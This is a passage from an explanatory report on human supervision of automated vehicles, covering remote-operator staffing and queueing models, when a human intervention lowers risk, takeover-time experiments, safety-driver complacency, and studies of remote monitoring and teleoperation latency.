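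Cummings and Mitchell tested their idea with a simulation in which each operator supervised four military drones. The predicted capacity fell by as much as 67% when they included waiting time, and most of the waiting came from operators who had lost track of the situation. Even with highly automated drones that needed a person only for exceptions, it fell by 36%. Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which people performed much worse once they were busy for more than 70% of the time. By that rule, the person with eleven robots should have only seven, before any allowance for waiting.

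These formulas give upper limits, and even those may be too high. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, a 2025 dissertation, argues that neglect time conflates the robot's abilities with the person's behavior. Olsen and Goodrich had already encountered this problem. Users who don't trust a robot step in early, which shortens its measured neglect time. A designer can also lengthen neglect time just by slowing the robot down.

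A more serious problem for safety is that neglect time measures how often a machine needs help on average, not how quickly it needs it. If a car goes 20 hours between problems and each takes a minute to fix, its fan-out is 1,201. But if one of those problems is a pedestrian 40 meters ahead, the person supervising the car has less than three seconds to act. Fan-out is a sensible way to plan for questions that can wait, but it shouldn't be used to claim that one person can keep 1,201 cars from crashing.

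### The queue on an ordinary day

Large fleets pool their operators, so a request goes to whoever is free. The average number of operators at work at any moment is

a = n × r × s

where n is the number of vehicles on the road, r is the number of requests per vehicle per hour, and s is the time each request takes, in hours. Take 3,000 vehicles, about the size of Waymo's fleet, and assume that all of them are on the road. If each sends one 30-second request an hour, then a = 3,000 × 1 × 30/3,600 = 25. If each sends six 60-second requests an hour, a = 300. The request rates and durations are assumptions, and they change the answer twelvefold with the same cars on the same streets. A supervision ratio is therefore hard to interpret unless the company also discloses how often its cars ask for help and for how long.

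Fan-out gives the same numbers. A car that needs 30 seconds of help every hour has a fan-out of 120, and 3,000/120 is 25.

A company with exactly 25 operators would be in trouble, though. Requests arrive irregularly, and time lost when nobody is asking doesn't come back when everyone is. Call centers use the Erlang C formula to work out the chance that a caller has to wait, and Goodall applies it to remote operators. With m operators on duty and an average load of a, the chance is

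P = B/(A + B), where B = (aᵐ/m!) × m/(m − a) and A is the sum of aⁱ/i! for i from 0 to m − 1

The formula holds only when m is larger than a. It also assumes that requests arrive independently and that their lengths follow a particular probability distribution. For 30-second requests and a load of 25, the formula gives the following results.

| Operators on duty | Share of time busy | Requests that wait | Average wait for those |
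|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 96% | 78% | 30 seconds |
| 30 | 83% | 25% | 6 seconds |
| 36 | 69% | 3% | 3 seconds |

With 36 operators on duty, or one for every 83 cars, the load stays just under the 70% limit and almost nobody waits. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) turns this kind of calculation into a rule for choosing the smallest number of supervisors that keeps the risk of overload below a level the company has set in advance.

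Large pools look safe in this model because random peaks in demand partly cancel out. Goodall estimated that if every vehicle in the United States were automated, lowering the tolerated failure rate from one in a hundred to one in a billion would require only 6.3% more operators. That small increase deserves suspicion because the model assumes that vehicles need help independently of one another.

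### When many machines ask at once

Vehicles in the same city are affected by the same storms, power cuts, street closures and software. Tandon and colleagues list several cases in which robotaxis stopped at about the same time, including one during severe weather in Austin. When a common cause makes many vehicles request help at once, the average rate of requests is no longer a useful guide.

Suppose that 600 of the 3,000 cars need 30 seconds of help at the same moment, while ordinary requests keep coming. The extra work is five operator-hours. Spread over an hour, it would raise the average load from 25 busy operators to 30, which 36 operators should handle comfortably. But because the 600 requests arrive together, the last of those cars waits about eight minutes if operators answer in order. Only 11 operators' worth of time is spare beyond the ordinary load, so the queue takes about 27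 minutes to clear, or 55 minutes if each of the 600 requests takes a minute.

Traffic builds up behind stopped cars while they wait for an operator. With the earlier assumption of 600 cars an hour, about 80 vehicles would come up behind the last car in the queue before an operator looked at its request. Those vehicles block others, some of which may be robotaxis that then request help too. Stanford CIS, the university's Center for Internet and Society, noted that stalled robotaxis had blocked one another during the San Francisco power outage of December 2025. Operators may then have to free cars in a certain order, which is difficult if the system treats each request as a separate problem. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) acknowledged that a spike in requests during that outage had created a backlog.

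Smaller clusters matter as well. If 25 operators are busy on average and requests are independent, the number busy typically varies by about 5 either way. If the same requests come in groups of ten, it varies by about 12, so the company needs more than twice as many spare operators for the same amount of work. Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, worked out staffing for requests that arrive in large batches, but in their model each batch comes from a single car, which sends many possible future scenes to many people at once so that it has advice ready before it arrives. They still found remote support far more efficient than a safety driver in every car. This is a fair conclusion about cost, but it doesn't cover a whole city of cars requesting help at once.

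In an emergency scenario, Goodall added a million cars to US roads during the busiest hour of the night shift, as if people were fleeing an attack. More than half of all requests then had to wait, but only for eight seconds on average. That short wait depends on the assumption that each car still requests help at its usual rate, once every 397 hours. In a real evacuation, with closed roads and police directing traffic by hand, cars would presumably need it far more often.

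Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, considered the extreme case in which every car needs a remote driver at once. Boston alone would need 147,000 of them, whereas his earlier model assigned 19,072 operators to the entire country. Most of those operators would be off duty, because they work in shifts.

No company will pay thousands of people to wait for a rare emergency. *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned for Scaling AV Operations* (Rudin, Lettie and colleagues, 2025) recommends staffing ratios that can adapt as conditions change, but a power cut can fill the queue of requests before extra staff can arrive. Reducing the number of requests is more promising. Operations centers can mark off an area for the whole fleet to avoid, which could replace hundreds of separate requests with one decision. A long queue is also much less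 dangerous if cars can get out of the traffic lane before they ask for help.

Letting each operator handle several requests in parallel may help a little. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) found this feasible within limits set mainly by how long a vehicle could go without attention. However, its participants were alert and rested, which operators in the second hour of a citywide emergency would not be.

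### When an intervening person lowers the risk

A person who acts in time can still do the wrong thing. To see when supervision helps overall, divide a machine's operation into short situations, such as one minute of driving each, and define:

- p, the share of situations in which the machine would fail and cause harm if left alone
- H, the average harm from such a failure
- c, the share of those failures that the person prevents
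- e, the share of the other situations in which the person intervenes wrongly
- h, the average harm from a wrong intervention

Without the person, the expected harm per situation is pH. With the person, it is p(1 − c)H + (1 − p)eh: the failures that get through, plus the errors that the person introduces. The second amount is smaller than the first when

pcH > (1 − p)eh

or, rearranged, when

e < c × [p/(1 − p)] × (H/h)

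Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, used the same factors to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures: how often each misses a failure or raises a false alarm, how serious those errors are, and how common failures are.

Some invented numbers show how demanding the condition is. Suppose the machine would fail in one situation in 10,000, the person prevents 60% of those failures, and a failure is ten times as harmful as a wrong intervention. The person then lowers the risk only if they intervene wrongly in fewer than 6 of every 10,000 normal situations. If the software improves until it fails once in 100,000 situations, the limit drops to 6 in 100,000. A supervisor who used to lower the risk can therefore start to raise it without behaving any differently. In practice, the share of failures the person prevents would probably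 fall too, since people miss more failures when failures are rare.

The value of c depends on all four conditions for meaningful oversight, and therefore on the distances at the start of this section. A monitor who needs 13 seconds to act cannot stop a car traveling at 50 km/h from hitting a pedestrian 40 meters ahead. In that case c is zero, so the right-hand side of the condition is zero, and any wrong intervention makes matters worse. The same monitor may be well worth having for a robot traveling at 8 km/h toward a flooded underpass 40 meters away. A single figure for "the effect of human supervision" would average over these cases and would not accurately describe either one.

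Event-driven support has a large advantage here, because the machine requests help when it is likely to be wrong. If its own plan would cause harm in 5% of these cases and the other numbers stay the same, the person can spoil up to 32% of the sound plans and still reduce the risk. If wrong advice is as harmful as the machine's own failures, the limit drops to about 3%, which is still far looser than the limit for someone who watches everything. This advantage covers only failures in situations that the machine recognizes as difficult.

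Waiting belongs in the calculation as well. If w is the average harm per situation from machines that stand still until a person answers, supervision helps only when

pcH > (1 − p)eh + w

On a quiet day, w may be close to zero. When hundreds of cars are waiting in traffic for someone to confirm plans that were already sound, w grows while the benefit stays the same. A confirmation step that improves safety on most days can therefore reduce it during a citywide emergency, even if every answer is correct.

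The number of machines per person affects both sides. With too many machines, the person notices problems late or not at all, which lowers c, and w rises. Too few can raise e. In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), supervisors with only three simulated cars tended to micromanage them and ordered unnecessary handovers. These handovers are often harmless, but they transfer control from software that was working properly to a person who has only just connected. Adding staff is therefore not always safer, at least when their job is to watch.

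The errors people introduce have received less attention than the failures they catch. Crandall and colleagues mention in a footnote that human interaction may make a robot perform worse. Rudin and colleagues want companies to treat remote assistance as safety-critical until enough evidence shows that it adds no risk. The measures they propose include the number of collisions that involve remote assistance.

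That count would help estimate e and h, though somebody would have to judge whether the advice contributed to each collision. Estimating c is harder, because a failure that a person prevents leaves no crash to count. A company could replay interventions in simulation to see what the software would have done alone, but the result would depend on how realistically the simulated pedestrians and drivers behave in the seconds after the point where the person stepped in.

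## Experiments with people inside the vehicle

In an experiment, researchers can stage a failure, so they know how many people faced it and how many coped. They have done this in simulators and on test tracks. They have also filmed drivers on ordinary roads for weeks at a time.

In most of these experiments, the car issues a takeover request, which is a sound, message or vibration that signals the driver to take control. This design suits Level 3 automation, but a safety driver must also notice failures that trigger no request. Researchers have studied such failures much less. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a review of 129 studies by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), only 34 of 520 test conditions had no takeover request.

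### Responding to a takeover request

Zhang and colleagues measured takeover time from the request, or from the critical event if there was no request, until the driver first braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

The average takeover time is 2.72 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 38 meters. If an obstacle comes into view 40 meters ahead, a driver who takes that long starts braking about two meters before hitting it. The average was 2.25 seconds when a collision was close and 3.95 seconds when nothing was pressing. Drivers who have time tend to use it, for example to check the mirrors, so a long takeover time is not always a bad sign.

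The review also compared conditions within the same experiment, which isolates the effect of a single change.

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the car reaches its limit | +1.35 s |
| Driver is holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Driver's eyes are closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic is present | +0.49 s |
| Driver is doing a visual task, hands free | +0.29 s |
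| Car issues a takeover request | −0.58 s |
| Driver has already had one takeover | −1.00 s |
| Request uses sound or vibration, not only a visual signal | −1.41 s |

The results for closed eyes, traffic, and sound or vibration each rest on five or fewer studies.

The one-second gain on a second takeover probably comes partly from practice and partly from expectation, since someone who has just had one request knows another may follow. Most of the studies tested each person under several conditions, so their averages are likely to understate how long a driver would take to respond to a first real failure after months of smooth driving. The averages also omit people who never responded. Crashes tend to involve the slowest responses, and Zhang and colleagues warn against using their averages to estimate crash risk or to decide how much warning is enough.

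### Why a quick reaction is not the same as control

Takeover time ends when the driver first acts, which may be well before the driver has worked out where to steer and has the car under control. In *Vehicle Automation Field Test*, a closed-track study by Morales-Alvarez, Smirnov and colleagues (2020), 13 drivers put their hands back on the wheel 0.7 seconds after a request if they had been doing nothing else, and after 1.2 seconds if they had been typing on a phone.

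*Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* describes a simulator experiment in which the car reached the limit of its steering in a bend. Drivers took 1.18 to 1.74 seconds to start steering, which is fast by the standards of the review, but all 32 still crossed into the oncoming lane. In a second test, the car braked for no reason, and 25 of the 32 failed to override it with the accelerator, although half the group had received an explanation of the system.

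On real roads, the danger often keeps growing after the driver takes over. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with Level 2 assistance. They measured the time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision reached a lower minimum in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before.

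The drivers didn't necessarily make things worse, because the time to collision can keep falling after a driver rightly starts to brake. Suppose a car is 30 meters behind another and closing at 10 m/s, so the time to collision is 3 seconds. If the driver brakes gently and reduces the closing speed by 2 m/s over the next second, the gap shrinks to 21 meters and the time to collision drops to 2.6 seconds. To make it rise at once, the driver would have to brake hard enough to cut the closing speed by more than 3.3 m/s each second (the closing speed squared, divided by the gap).

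In takeovers where the driver braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the assistance switched off. Wang and Zhou estimate that about three quarters of the closing conflicts ended within five seconds. They could not observe what the assistance would have done if the driver had left it on, so their data cannot show how many crashes the drivers prevented.

The type of hazard also affects how long drivers take to deal with it. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) gave 38 drivers in a simulator a spoken takeover request before either a crashed car in the lane or a pedestrian who walked into the road and stopped. They timed the maneuver from the first control input until the driver had cleared the hazard. Maneuvers were longer and more variable with the pedestrian, presumably because drivers had to guess what the person would do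 next. Holding a conversation or doing a memory task beforehand mattered less. However, the simulator recorded the car's motion only once per second, too coarsely to reveal small effects, and both tasks left the driver's eyes free, unlike reading a phone.

### Noticing a failure that the car does not announce

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) ran three test-track experiments with 106 drivers to test whether they would step in when a highly reliable car failed without warning. The result most relevant to safety drivers comes from 76 of them, whose reactions Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) later analyzed in detail in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*.

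Each of the 76 drivers sat at the wheel of a Volvo that seemed to drive itself but was controlled by a person in the back seat. It followed another car at up to 70 km/h. The researchers had told the drivers that the system had limits and might not handle objects in the lane, and that they had to supervise it and intervene when necessary. Sixty of them learned this in a detailed classroom session. Drivers who looked away too often or for too long got a reminder to watch the road. After 30 minutes, the car in front suddenly left the lane, revealing an inflatable car or a garbage bag about three seconds ahead. The Volvo did not brake or warn the driver.

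Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it. With a sample of this size, the true share could plausibly be between 19% and 39%. The drivers prevented about 72% of the collisions, with clear instructions and after supervising for only half an hour.

The drivers also had more than three seconds' notice, because the object first came into view when it was 11 seconds ahead, as the car passed over a crest, before the lead car hid it again. In the larger of the two experiments, the typical driver showed surprise about seven seconds or more before reaching the object but started to steer only about a second and a half before reaching it. Those who crashed reacted later than the others, and about half of them never steered.

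Of the 21 drivers who crashed, 95% said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. All 21 reported high trust in its ability to handle the situation, and none of the 26 drivers with low trust crashed. The researchers asked about trust only after the event, so the outcome may have influenced the answers. The drivers who crashed had noticed the object and were free to steer around it, but they did not realize in time that they had to act.

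The setting may have exaggerated the problem. There was no other traffic, the objects were soft, and people in a study have good reason to believe the researchers will keep them safe. Waiting to see what the car would do may have felt less risky than it would have on a public road.

Newer simulator studies have found similar effects. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026), drivers began responding to hazards later, and with less time left before a collision, when they supervised the car than when they drove it. Most responded proactively when driving themselves. In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 34 people in a Level 3 simulator. In manual driving, participants looked consistently at the road. Under automation, they spent long periods looking at a tablet that showed the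 car's status and upcoming events, even though they had no side task. A screen that helps drivers understand the automation can therefore also draw their eyes away from the road.

### What changes over weeks of use

Thirty minutes is short compared with a working day, and trust can grow quickly. In *Do you trust me?*, most people who had spent a couple of hours in a seemingly automated car on public roads did nothing when it swerved to avoid a sudden hazard. That was reasonable because the car was already dealing with the hazard, but every such success gives the driver another reason to wait the next time.

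The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have followed drivers for longer. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial in which ten volunteers drove a Volvo with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that steers and keeps its distance from the car ahead. The researchers counted drivers as disengaged when they handled electronics or took their hands off the wheel. At first, drivers were disengaged about as often with Pilot Assist as without it. After a month, drivers using the system were more than twice as likely to be disengaged as at the start, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*.

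*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) studied 29 drivers in three groups. Two groups were more distracted with Pilot Assist in the second half of the month than in the first. The third was distracted more than 30% of the time from the beginning. This group had the newest version of the car's attention reminders, but the researchers had also recruited it from frequent highway drivers, and the system works best on highways. The study therefore can't show whether the new reminders helped.

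IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes how 14 people new to Tesla's Autopilot adapted to its attention reminders in a parallel study. The car checked their attention only by sensing turning force on the steering wheel. It issued 3,858 warnings in just over 12,000 miles, about one every three miles. Between the first and fourth weeks, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26%, while the rate of warnings that escalated because the driver responded too slowly fell by 64%.

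Drivers looked away and took both hands off the wheel more often around the reminders, because they had learned how quickly they needed to nudge the wheel. A company that looked only at escalated warnings would wrongly conclude that its drivers were becoming more attentive. These field trials were small and staged no failures, so they show that people watch the road less but not how many hazards they would miss.

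### Do the results apply to professional safety drivers?

These studies mostly tested ordinary drivers. Published studies of trained professional safety drivers are hard to find, although the companies that employ them presumably have plenty of data.

Gerling Konrad, Berrio and colleagues (2023), in *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation*, had seven people act as safety drivers on a route in Sydney. A camera recorded which way their heads pointed, and software compared this with the positions of the vehicles and pedestrians that the car had detected at a busy junction. It classed attention as low in 10 of 25 cases. This doesn't establish that attention was poor in those cases, because the method sorts cases into two groups by similarity and would put some in the lower group even if everyone had been attentive. The researchers also saw attention decline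 as people got used to the car, which is consistent with the field trials. They staged no failures either.

Professional safety drivers have some advantages. They know that they are testing unfinished software, they learn where it tends to fail, and an employer can ban phones and check that drivers comply. They also have little reason to trust the car too much if it makes several mistakes a day. In the Swedish test-track study, only drivers with high trust crashed.

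That last advantage shrinks as the software improves and failures become rarer. Telling people about the system's limits doesn't fully counteract this. Victor and colleagues told their drivers about the limits, and more than a quarter still crashed. Their finding about expectations therefore probably applies to professionals, especially those who supervise mature software, but the exact crash share probably doesn't. Takeover times from experiments in which people read or held a phone are also a poor guide to how quickly professionals take over, because a safety driver should be doing neither.

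### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Warnings that drivers can hear or feel have the best support. They shorten reactions considerably compared with a visual signal alone. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, a newer analysis of 51 studies, links takeover alerts to response times about 65% shorter. But a car can only warn about trouble it detects. Pipkorn and colleagues expect that a warning would have made their drivers respond earlier to the object in the lane, though they did not test this. To help with unannounced failures, the warning would have to come from a system that can detect what the main software misses, such as a separate collision alarm.

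Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no measurable difference to crashes on the Swedish test track. Nine of 30 drivers with this rule crashed, compared with 12 of 46 without it, but these groups are too small to rule out a moderate benefit. Pipkorn and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a car drifted out of its lane without warning. Drivers intervened more successfully if the car had told them to hold the wheel whenever they ignored reminders to watch the road. Holding the wheel may help more with drifts because correcting one takes only a small turn of the wheel, whereas avoiding an obstacle requires the driver to decide that the car will not do it.

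In Victor and colleagues' experiments, reminders based on gaze monitoring kept drivers' eyes on the road, and a camera is presumably harder to fool than a steering sensor, which registers a quick nudge of the wheel. But gaze monitoring could not show which of the drivers looking at the garbage bag were about to steer around it.

Gaze over a longer period may be more informative. About 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road during the preceding half hour. Just before the object first came into view, drivers who later crashed were looking ahead about 70% of the time, compared with 86% for those who did not. An employer could relieve drivers who show such a pattern, but none of these studies tested whether that prevents crashes. Head monitoring has weaker support, because people can move their eyes without turning their heads, and the Sydney study did not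 check its ratings against an independent measure of attention.

The evidence for shift limits and rotation comes mainly from laboratory work such as Mackworth's test of rest breaks. None of the experiments described here compared shift lengths or had two drivers take turns. Regular breaks are a sensible precaution against drowsiness and wandering attention, but they would probably do little to help a rested driver who is watching the road and expects the car to brake.

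Experiments also have not directly shown that a second person in the car helps. If each of two people missed 28% of failures independently, both would miss about 8%. Real pairs would do worse, because they have seen the same car perform well and are likely to make the same mistake about what it will do next. A colleague in the passenger seat also usually has to alert the driver, which uses up part of the three seconds. The stronger argument for a second person may be that people are less likely to pick up a phone or fall asleep with a coworker beside them. Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars before the Tempe crash.

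Practice looks more promising than another reminder. Zhang and colleagues recommend preparing and training drivers to take over instead of designing more kinds of takeover request, and the one-second gain on a second takeover suggests that experience helps. Staging unannounced failures on a closed track every few months would give safety drivers recent experience of a car that does not act when it should. The company could also measure how many failures its drivers miss.

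## Experiments with remote operators

A safety driver who realizes late that the car will not act can still see the road directly and press the brake. A remote operator relies on a screen and delayed controls, and may be looking at a different vehicle when the trouble starts. Researchers have tested remote operators with simulated cars, recorded video and a few real vehicles. In most of these experiments the vehicle stops or sends a request, so we learn much more about how well people deal with a problem they know about than about whether they would notice one that the software had missed.

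### How many cars can one person watch?

Older estimates of how many automated vehicles or robots one person can supervise range from two to twelve, according to *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, a study by Adam Bogg and Stewart Birrell at Coventry University. In most of the research behind those estimates, people both watched the machines and helped them, so the results depended heavily on how long each problem took to fix. Bogg and Birrell's 24 participants only watched, and handed any car that needed help to an imaginary colleague.

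In Bogg and Birrell's *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (2026), each participant watched three, five, seven and nine cars in separate 15-minute trials, on a 50-inch screen that showed one video per car. The cars drove around a simulated Coventry and stopped now and then, for about 20 seconds on average. Most stops were ordinary, for a traffic light or a passenger. About once every ten minutes, each car made a stop that the researchers had designed to raise doubt. The car might request help, stay put after the light turned green, stand blocked at a junction, or stop without giving a reason. These stops lasted 51 seconds on average.

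Participants had the best situation awareness with five cars and monitored best with five to seven. With only three, they often called for help that the car didn't need. Coventry University announced that performance dropped considerably with nine cars, but according to the paper's abstract, people could handle temporary surges to nine without significant degradation. The accounts may differ because a drop in the averages was too small to establish with 24 people. No trial lasted longer than 15 minutes, so the study supports at most a brief peak of nine cars.

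The average response of 13 seconds may also not show how quickly operators can react. The cars had already stopped, and most stopped cars soon moved off again, so it was often right to wait. The screen also marked a car in amber once it had stood still for ten seconds. If the researchers timed responses from the moment a car stopped, the average response came about three seconds after the amber signal, and operators may have been waiting for it. They would probably react faster to an obvious hazard, but only if they were already looking at the right screen.

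In *Simultaneous Remote Monitoring of Multiple Automated Vehicles*, Shoffner and Feng (2024) asked people to detect automation failures in one or two simulated vehicles. Participants were about as accurate with two vehicles as with one, but their workload was higher. Feng has said that people monitor two vehicles very well and four much worse, but this experiment did not test more than two.

A monitor could comfortably watch five cars in Coventry but find four too many elsewhere, because problems stay visible for different lengths of time. If a monitor watching n cars looks at each screen in turn for two seconds, a full round takes 2n seconds. If a problem is visible for D seconds, the chance that the monitor looks at the right screen during that time is (D + 2)/(2n), up to a maximum of 100%.

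| Cars | Full round | Chance of a look at a 3-second problem | Chance of a look at a 51-second problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 s | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 8 s | 63% | 100% |
| 5 | 10 s | 50% | 100% |
| 9 | 18 s | 28% | 100% |

Peripheral vision would improve these odds in practice, and glimpses too short to understand would worsen them. A limit of five to seven cars is reasonable for spotting vehicles that have stopped, but four may already be too many if the company expects its monitors to prevent collisions.

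The Coventry trials were also busy. A doubtful stop came up about every two minutes with five cars, and nearly every minute with nine. Such busy trials are a good way to find out when people become overloaded, but they can't show how somebody watches five cars in the third hour of an uneventful shift.

When a car's message requested help, participants sent it 92% of the time. When the message did not, they held back 94% of the time. The second figure covers mostly ordinary stops, so it doesn't show how many unreported problems people missed. But the results suggest that participants relied on the car's own assessment, which is worrying if monitors are supposed to catch the software's mistakes.

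### Distraction between requests

The 5.3-second delay from distraction that Newcastle University reported comes from an experiment by Li and colleagues (2024), *Quantifying the Remote Driver's Interaction with 5G-Enabled Level 4 Automated Vehicles*. They used a real 40-tonne electric truck on a delivery route between a logistics company and Nissan's plant in northeast England. A safety driver stayed on board and could talk to the remote driver over a headset. At some points the truck needed a "go" or "no go" from the remote driver, and at others it stopped and handed over the driving.

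In one condition, the remote drivers watched the truck the whole time with their hands off the wheel. In the other, they read on a tablet until a request arrived. Those who had been watching made their first response, a hand movement or a spoken reply, after 2.9 seconds on average, compared with 8.2 seconds for those who had been reading. Reading also delayed the decision by 4.2 seconds.

The distracted drivers first responded 5.3 seconds later than undistracted drivers but made their decisions only 4.2 seconds later. If both averages cover the same requests, they spent about a second less between their first response and their decision. Someone who has just looked up from a tablet has more to take in, so the distracted drivers may have rushed.

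The truck had already stopped when it handed over the driving, so a slow response only left it standing a little longer. That is a minor problem on the private roads where the project operates, unlike a slow response in a moving vehicle.

Companies have a strong incentive to give remote operators something else to do. One of the nine remote operation specialists interviewed for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (Wolf, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) stressed that remote operation is profitable only if operators use their waiting time for other tasks, such as monitoring the fleet. The partners in the Newcastle project also expect one remote driver to oversee several trucks, according to Newcastle University. A driver with several trucks can't watch each of them all the time, so the 2.9 seconds would be hard to maintain.

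The remote drivers' workload was higher when reading than when watching, and highest when driving. A remote driver who has just steered a truck out of trouble may therefore not be in the best state to handle the next request for help.

### Where the 300-millisecond figure comes from

Some engineers treat 300 milliseconds as the longest latency a remote driver can tolerate. *Measuring the Feasibility of Teleoperated Driving in Mobile Networks* (Neumeier, 2019) lists 250 milliseconds as the maximum for remote driving and adds that 300 is tolerable "based on user study".

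*Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) summarizes what is apparently a simulator study by Neumeier and colleagues. The study compared delays of 0, 150 and 300 milliseconds in tasks such as parking, a double curve and a course marked with pylons. A delay of 150 milliseconds did not significantly impair driving. At 300 milliseconds, people drove clearly worse in demanding tasks, especially on the pylon course, though they often coped in simple or slow ones.

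The longest delay in the experiment, 300 milliseconds, caused trouble when the driving was hard. The trouble seems to begin somewhere between 150 and 300 milliseconds in difficult places, and at longer delays in easy ones. The part with the pylons is probably closer to the situations in which a car would call a remote driver.

It is also often unclear what a reported delay includes, so two studies that both report "300 milliseconds" may have tested very different delays. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues had 25 people drive a simulated car remotely past obstacles such as a rolling box, a construction site and pedestrians getting off a bus. They added 100 or 300 milliseconds of delay, but measured 413 milliseconds in the equipment itself, so participants drove with total delays of about 500 to 700 milliseconds. At 50 km/h, a car covers almost 6 meters in 413 milliseconds and about 10 meters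 in 700.

The same experiment varied the quality of the video. The best condition had no added delay and video at 9,000 kilobits per second, and the others had video at 2,000 or 500. Both delay and poor video increased the load on drivers and made their driving modestly worse. With 300 milliseconds of added delay and video at 2,000 kilobits per second, average speed stayed within 2 km/h of the average in the best condition. The researchers could not establish this for video at 500 kilobits per second.

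That is only mildly reassuring, because speed is a weak measure of safety and even the best condition had a delay of 0.4 seconds. The more useful finding is that delay and poor video acted largely independently, so a company that can't shorten the delay can still help its drivers by improving the picture.

Trautmannsheimer and colleagues also describe an experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues on compressed video. Participants noticed the loss of quality and felt they were performing worse before their reactions slowed measurably. Operators' complaints about picture quality are therefore worth taking seriously as an early warning that their reactions may slow.

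Delay varies widely on real networks. Tests in US cities found an average of 82 milliseconds on 4G mobile networks, while another US study recorded delays of up to 358 milliseconds. These figures exclude the time that cameras, video processing and screens add. A connection can therefore be fine on most streets but inadequate on a few. Akbari and Ravani reached roughly this conclusion in *Evaluation of remote operation of truck-mounted attenuator (TMA)-equipped shadow vehicles*, after testing remote driving for California's transport department, which uses trucks with crash cushions to shield road crews. They judged remote driving viable where mobile coverage is good and the road is not too tight or complex.

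### Choosing a path or turning a wheel

Remote driving is demanding because the operator has to give continuous input while watching delayed video. *Should Teleoperation Be like Driving in a Car?* (2024) argues that the resulting workload makes errors and accidents more likely, and that most attempts to help have changed only what the operator sees. Another option is to have the operator give the vehicle a path and let the software steer along it, so that the delay no longer affects every small correction.

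*Introducing ROADS* compared three ways of giving a car a path through highway roadworks. Participants could choose one of up to three paths the software suggested, click a series of waypoints, or draw the path with the mouse. One to four cars requested help at once, and participants had two minutes to get them all through. The cars handled speed and collision avoidance themselves but did not check whether the path made sense.

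| Way of giving the path | Fewest inputs per car at the standard zoom | Workload (out of 20) | Usability (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a suggested path | 3 | 6.1 | 82 |
| Clicking waypoints | 7 | 8.0 | 65 |
| Drawing the path | 10 | 9.7 | 58 |

The number of inputs accounts for much of the difference. An operator with four cars and 120 seconds has to make an input every three seconds when drawing paths, but only every ten seconds when choosing from suggestions. Zooming out reduces the number of inputs, but participants still left far more requests unresolved when they had to draw paths for four cars. They also kept the cars closer to the middle of the lane when they chose from suggestions.

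Average workload rose from 5.5 with one car to 7.8 with two, 8.9 with three and 9.5 with four. The second car caused the largest increase, so much of the burden may come from having to divide attention at all. Shoffner and Feng's participants also found two vehicles harder than one, although they only watched.

An operator choosing from suggested paths might accept a dangerous one. This experiment did not test that risk, because the software kept offering paths along the available lanes. Choosing from suggestions also works only if the software can find a path. If the car's model of the scene is wrong, the software may offer nothing useful, and the operator then needs waypoints or a similar tool. Participants asked to be able to switch between methods.

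The experiment left out remote driving, so it can't show how much better any of these methods is than a steering wheel. The researchers cited a warning by Cummings and colleagues that it would be unsafe to ask a remote operator to take over a fast vehicle within seconds. They also left out latency. Their 23 participants were 24 years old on average, had no experience of remote operation and played video games for about 13 hours a week. Some asked for a reverse function that the system already had, so they evidently hadn't learned all of its functions.

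### What to show the operator

Extra information can make it harder for a remote operator to understand a scene. In a doctoral thesis, Mutzenich (2022) found that people viewing a scene remotely had worse situation awareness when they were also shown a rear-view picture. An extra picture takes time to look at, and an operator who has just connected to a vehicle may have more urgent things to work out.

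Alerts can also have unexpected effects. On the Coventry screen, a car's video had a green border while the car was moving. The border turned amber after the car had stood still for ten seconds, if the car predicted that it would move again soon, and red if it might be stuck for good. Bogg and Birrell expected that without the amber signal, people would overlook stuck cars. To test this, they left the signal out for one car's last stop in each trial.

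Instead, people called for help more often without the signal, both when the car needed it and when it did not. The amber signal had apparently reassured them that the car understood its own situation. In terms of signal detection, it gave people a stricter criterion for calling but didn't clearly make them better at telling a stuck car from a waiting one. Its absence always came at the end of a trial, after people had learned to expect the signal, so some may have taken this for a fault.

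The longer a car stood still, the more likely people were to intervene (correlation 0.83). More than half of all unnecessary interventions came while passengers were getting in or out. These stops lasted 45 seconds on average, and the screen didn't show any progress. Participants suggested a camera inside the car or updates about the passengers. Either could improve participants' judgment by giving them evidence they lacked.

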